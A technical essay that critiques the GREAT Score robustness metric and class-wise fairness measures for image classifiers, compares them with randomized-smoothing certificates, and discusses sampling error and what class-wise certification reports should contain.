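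Li and colleagues present g(x) as a certified radius for the image and the mean as a lower bound on the average distance an attacker needs. This would be a different guarantee from the one smoothing gives:

| | GREAT Score | Smoothing certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier it describes | The original network | The smoothed classifier |
| Where the Gaussian noise enters | The random input to the image generator | The pixel values of the image |
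| Evidence for each image | Confidences on one clean image | Votes on about 100,000 noisy copies |
| Largest possible value | 1.25 | About 3.8σ |
| True label | Needed to compute the score | Needed only to check the answer |

The GREAT Score's claimed bound is false in general. Its proof relies on a lemma that a function averaged over Gaussian noise changes slowly when its input moves. Randomized smoothing adds the noise to the image that the attacker changes, so the lemma applies there. The GREAT Score instead averages over the generator's random input, which does not limit how fast the network's confidence changes when someone alters the pixels.

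For example, suppose a generator produces one-pixel images with a brightness of 0.49 for class A and 0.51 for class B, and the classifier is fully confident on both sides of its boundary at 0.5. Every image scores 1.25, but a brightness change of slightly more than 0.01 is enough to give any of them the wrong label.

The temperature, which controls how sharply a network's raw outputs turn into confidences, causes the same problem. Changing it does not alter any prediction, so it cannot change the distance an attacker needs. But the score of one CIFAR-10 model rose from 0.507 to 1.216 when Li and colleagues tuned the temperature. At a low enough temperature, a softmax gives every correctly classified image a score of 1.25 for any network, so the average score becomes 1.25 times the accuracy.

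The GREAT Score is therefore better read as an average confidence margin. It can still indicate robustness among similar models. Its ranking of 17 CIFAR-10 models correlated at 0.66 with that of RobustBench, a public benchmark that measures accuracy under attack. Tuning the temperature to match the results of an attack raised the correlation to 0.90. Shah and colleagues instead tuned it to match accuracy on clean images, which avoids running attacks, and reached 0.87. They used the default temperature to compare classes.

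The margins also say something about groups of people. Li and colleagues scored six services that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using 500 synthetic faces for each group. All six scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without them, and lower on young faces than on old ones. They then attacked one of the services, DeepFace. Its accuracy under attack was 66% with glasses and 89% without, and 73% for young faces and 84% for old ones, the same order as the scores. (Another classifier supplied the gender labels, so its mistakes may have affected some groups more than others.)

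### Four measures of inequality

Splitting the score by class is simple, because the average over all images is the weighted mean of the class averages. Shah and colleagues then summarise the class scores s_1 to s_K, whose mean is s̄, in four ways:

- The range is the highest class score minus the lowest.
- The Gini coefficient is Σ_i Σ_j |s_i − s_j| / (2K²s̄), or half the average difference between two classes drawn at random, divided by the mean. It is zero if all classes are equal and at most 0.9 for ten classes.
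- The worst-class score is the lowest s_k.
- The penalised mean is s̄ − λ × range, with λ = 0.5 in their tests.

The range measures absolute differences and the Gini coefficient relative ones. They can disagree, as this example with two classes shows:

| Class scores | Mean | Range | Gini | Worst class | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
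| Both doubled: 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both raised by 0.20: 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If both scores double, the range doubles and the Gini coefficient stays the same. Adding the same positive amount to both scores lowers the Gini coefficient without changing the range.

The penalised mean can rise when a model gets worse. With ten classes, lowering only the best class by 0.1 reduces the mean by 0.01. If that class stays the best, the range falls by 0.1, so the penalised mean rises by 0.04. The worst-class score does not have this flaw, but it measures only one class.

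All four measures would work equally well on smoothing results if certified accuracy at a fixed radius replaced the score. Nanda and colleagues had already compared each CIFAR class's average certified radius with that of the other classes, although Shah and colleagues state that nobody had combined class-wise smoothing certificates with measures of disparity.

### Results for 22 models

The test covered 17 models for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The worst CIFAR-10 class was "cat" in 13 models and "dog" in the other four. The best was "automobile" in ten, "horse" in five and "truck" in two. This agrees with the order that Mohapatra and colleagues found for smoothing and Xu and colleagues found for adversarial training. Shah and colleagues infer that these classes are weak because of the data rather than the training method. The consistency across models supports this, although all 17 were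 trained for robustness on the same dataset.

The table lists seven of the CIFAR-10 models by the short names Shah and colleagues give them. Accuracy under attack is the RobustBench figure for perturbations of up to 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy under attack | Mean score | Range | Gini | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 78.8% | 0.526 | 0.319 | 0.105 | 0.335 (cat) |
| Augustin2020 | 72.9% | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.142 | 0.218 (cat) |
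| Gowal_extra | 80.5% | 0.480 | 0.348 | 0.138 | 0.288 (cat) |
| Rebuffi_R18 | 75.9% | 0.302 | 0.326 | 0.193 | 0.121 (cat) |
| Rony2019 | 66.4% | 0.222 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.096 (cat) |
| Engstrom2019 | 69.2% | 0.126 | 0.234 | 0.327 | 0.024 (dog) |
| Wu2020 | 73.7% | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.047 (dog) |

Class scores are most useful for choosing between models with similar means. Augustin2020 and Gowal_extra have nearly the same mean, but Gowal_extra's worst-class score is about a third higher.

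On ImageNet, the five models' ranges were between 1.13 and 1.23, close to the maximum of 1.25. With 1,000 classes, nearly every model will have some class near the top of the scale and another near the bottom, so the range hardly distinguishes the models. Two of them, Wong2020 and Salman_R18, had a worst-class score of 0.000.

The same class came last in both models and in a third. Shah and colleagues call it "viaduct", but the identifier they give, n04525038, is ImageNet's code for "velvet". Photographs of velvet often show a dress or a cushion, so some of these errors may come from ambiguous labels, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for other ImageNet classes.

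### Are more robust models less fair?

Shah and colleagues base this conclusion on the range, which does grow with the average score. The other measures in their own results point the other way. These are the rank correlations across the 17 CIFAR-10 models, calculated from the published figures:

| | Range | Gini | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.90 | −0.81 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.60 | −0.67 | 0.74 |

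Models with higher average scores have larger absolute gaps but smaller relative ones, and their worst class usually scores higher. The mean and the three measures all come from the same class scores, which could by itself create a correlation. The second row therefore uses accuracy under attack, which comes from a separate test, and it shows the same pattern more weakly. In the five ImageNet models, the range also rises and the Gini coefficient falls as the average score increases.

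Engstrom2019 and Augustin_WRN_ext illustrate the disagreement. The best class scores 0.258 under Engstrom2019 and 0.654 under Augustin_WRN_ext, while the worst class scores 0.024 and 0.335. The best class gains more in absolute terms (0.396 against 0.311), but the ratio of the best class's score to the worst's falls from about 11 to about 2.

Even the relative comparison depends on which quantity is compared. The worst class's shortfall from the maximum of 1.25 is 1.2 times the best class's under Engstrom2019 and 1.5 times under Augustin_WRN_ext. The same reversal can occur with certified accuracy when one compares the shares of images that are not certified instead of the shares that are.

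All ten classes score higher under Augustin_WRN_ext, the more robust model, than under Engstrom2019. It is hard to call switching to it a loss of fairness unless equality between classes matters more than how well each class is protected. For a user who needs a minimum level of protection for every class, the relevant measure is the worst-class score, which mostly improves with average robustness.

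Absolute and relative gaps between classes also diverge under smoothing. In the 2020 measurements by Mohapatra and colleagues, the absolute gap narrowed at the highest noise levels only because the worst class had almost no accuracy left to lose. Reporting only the range of class accuracies would make this narrowing look like an improvement.

### Sampling error and the worst class

A class score is an average over a sample of images, so it contains sampling error. Shah and colleagues limit this error with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1.25. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured class score lies within

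√(π ln(2K/δ) / (4n))

of its true value, where K is the number of classes and n the number of images per class. At δ = 0.05, this is 0.069 for ten classes with 1,000 images each. The error in the range can be twice as large, or 0.137. Three of the CIFAR-10 models have a smaller range than that, so the bound does not rule out that their classes are equally robust.

For 1,000 classes with 50 images each, the formula gives 0.41 per class and 0.82 for the range. (The paper puts the bound at about 0.35, which does not match its own formula.) A class with a measured score of zero could have a true score of 0.41, which is higher than the two models' averages of 0.360 and 0.280.

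Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound here, and a direct calculation gives a tighter one. If the network misclassified all 50 images of the class, its true accuracy on that class is at most 18% with 95% confidence, after correcting for choosing the worst of 1,000 classes. The network is therefore weak on this class, but a zero in the sample does not show that it always gets the class wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 classes had a true accuracy of 10%, at least one of them would score zero by chance about 40% of the time. The published 0.000 is also rounded, so the network may have classified a few of the images correctly with tiny margins.

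The lowest of many estimates is also biased downwards, and the next table shows by how much. It assumes that every class has a true certified accuracy of exactly 60%, and gives the typical worst class and class gap that a study would measure:

| Images per class | Worst of 10 classes | Gap, 10 classes | Worst of 1,000 classes | Gap, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49% | 21 points | 37% | 45 points |
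| 400 | 56% | 8 points | 52% | 16 points |
| 1,000 | 58% | 5 points | 55% | 10 points |

With 50 images per class, a study of 1,000 identical classes would report a gap of 45 points. One can avoid this bias by using half of the images to find the worst class and the other half to measure it. Choosing the class before the test, such as cats on CIFAR-10, also avoids this bias.

ImageNet smoothing results usually cover too few images to audit class by class. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 images, so at least half of the 1,000 classes have no image, and a class with one image can only score 0% or 100%. A sample of that size could at best support figures for about ten broad groups of classes, such as dogs or vehicles, with around 50 images each.

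At 2019 speeds, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 noisy copies each would take 64 days on one graphics card. Using 10,000 copies would reduce this to about six days, so a class-wise study could certify more images. At σ = 0.5, the typical radius of an image with a vote share of 0.80 would fall only from 0.41 to 0.40, but the largest possible radius would fall from 1.9 to 1.6.

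### Smoothing results by class in 2026

Few smoothing papers from 2026 report certified accuracy by class. Li (2026) does so briefly in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. The classifiers are language models that read a description of a network connection and label it as normal or as a type of attack. An attacker can alter some features of the connection, such as packet sizes and port numbers, but not others, such as the server's replies. Li therefore adds noise only to the features the attacker can alter, and the certificate covers only changes to those features.

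The tests used three datasets, usually with 40 connections per class and 200 noisy copies of each connection. On the RT-IoT2022 dataset, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 ranged from 18% to 100% between classes, while the averages for the two models were 76% and 69%. The 18% must be 7 of 40 connections, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 32%. One class had only eight connections, so even a perfect result would leave an interval from 68% to 100%. The gap is therefore much too large to be sampling error, but its exact size is uncertain.

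In this application, certified accuracy matters most on the attack classes because an attacker wants malicious traffic to pass as normal. Li reports that certified accuracy on these classes matched or exceeded the average on the two datasets where the standard training worked, but one of the four results contradicts this. On HIKARI-2021, the model based on LLaMA3 averaged 82% overall but only 72% on the attack classes. With three equally weighted classes, this implies close to 100% on normal traffic.

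Two other papers show how easily readers can misinterpret an overall figure. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) compares adding noise to a sound wave with adding it to a spectrogram-like representation. The second gave higher certified accuracy, 68.4% against 65.5%, but the figures are not comparable because the two certificates cover different changes. In a test on spoken keywords, the share of correct answers with a positive certified radius stayed at about 92% as the noise increased, while the median radius grew about eightfold.

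*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of its certification results over five runs. The runs use the same model and test images and differ only in the random noise drawn for certification. The standard deviation therefore leaves out the variation between training runs and between samples of test images, which are usually the larger sources of error for a single class.

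### What a class-wise report should contain

A single certified accuracy for each class is better than one average, but it can hide very different problems. Consider two classes at σ = 0.5:

| Outcome | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, radius of at least 0.5 | 40% | 40% |
| Correct label, smaller radius | 45% | 10% |
| No label with a majority (abstention) | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong label with a certificate | 5% | 40% |

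Suppose two classes, A and B, both have a certified accuracy of 40% at radius 0.5. Most of class A's remaining images are classified correctly but have certified radii that are too small, while 40% of class B's images are certified for the wrong label. A report should therefore give certified accuracy for each class at several radii, starting at zero, and list abstentions separately from wrong labels.

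A confusion matrix with an extra entry per class for abstentions shows which wrong labels each class receives. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a method has improved results for cats by shifting errors to dogs, as happened in the tests by Xin and colleagues. Publishing a second matrix at a positive radius would show which wrong labels are certified at that radius.

An audit should also report the number of test images and a confidence interval for each figure. With 1,000 images per class and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval is about ±3 points for one class, or ±4.4 points to cover all ten classes at once. These intervals account only for the choice of test images. Mohapatra and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 4.8 points between training runs, which is larger than either margin, so a comparison of training methods needs several runs of each. Li reports intervals, abstention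 rates and curves over the radius, but mostly for whole datasets, and trained each model with a single random seed.

For CIFAR-10, most of this requires no extra computation. The certification procedure returns a label and a radius for each image or abstains, and Cohen and colleagues ran it on all 10,000 test images. Publishing those outputs with the true labels would let anyone calculate the curves, the intervals and the confusion matrix for certified labels.
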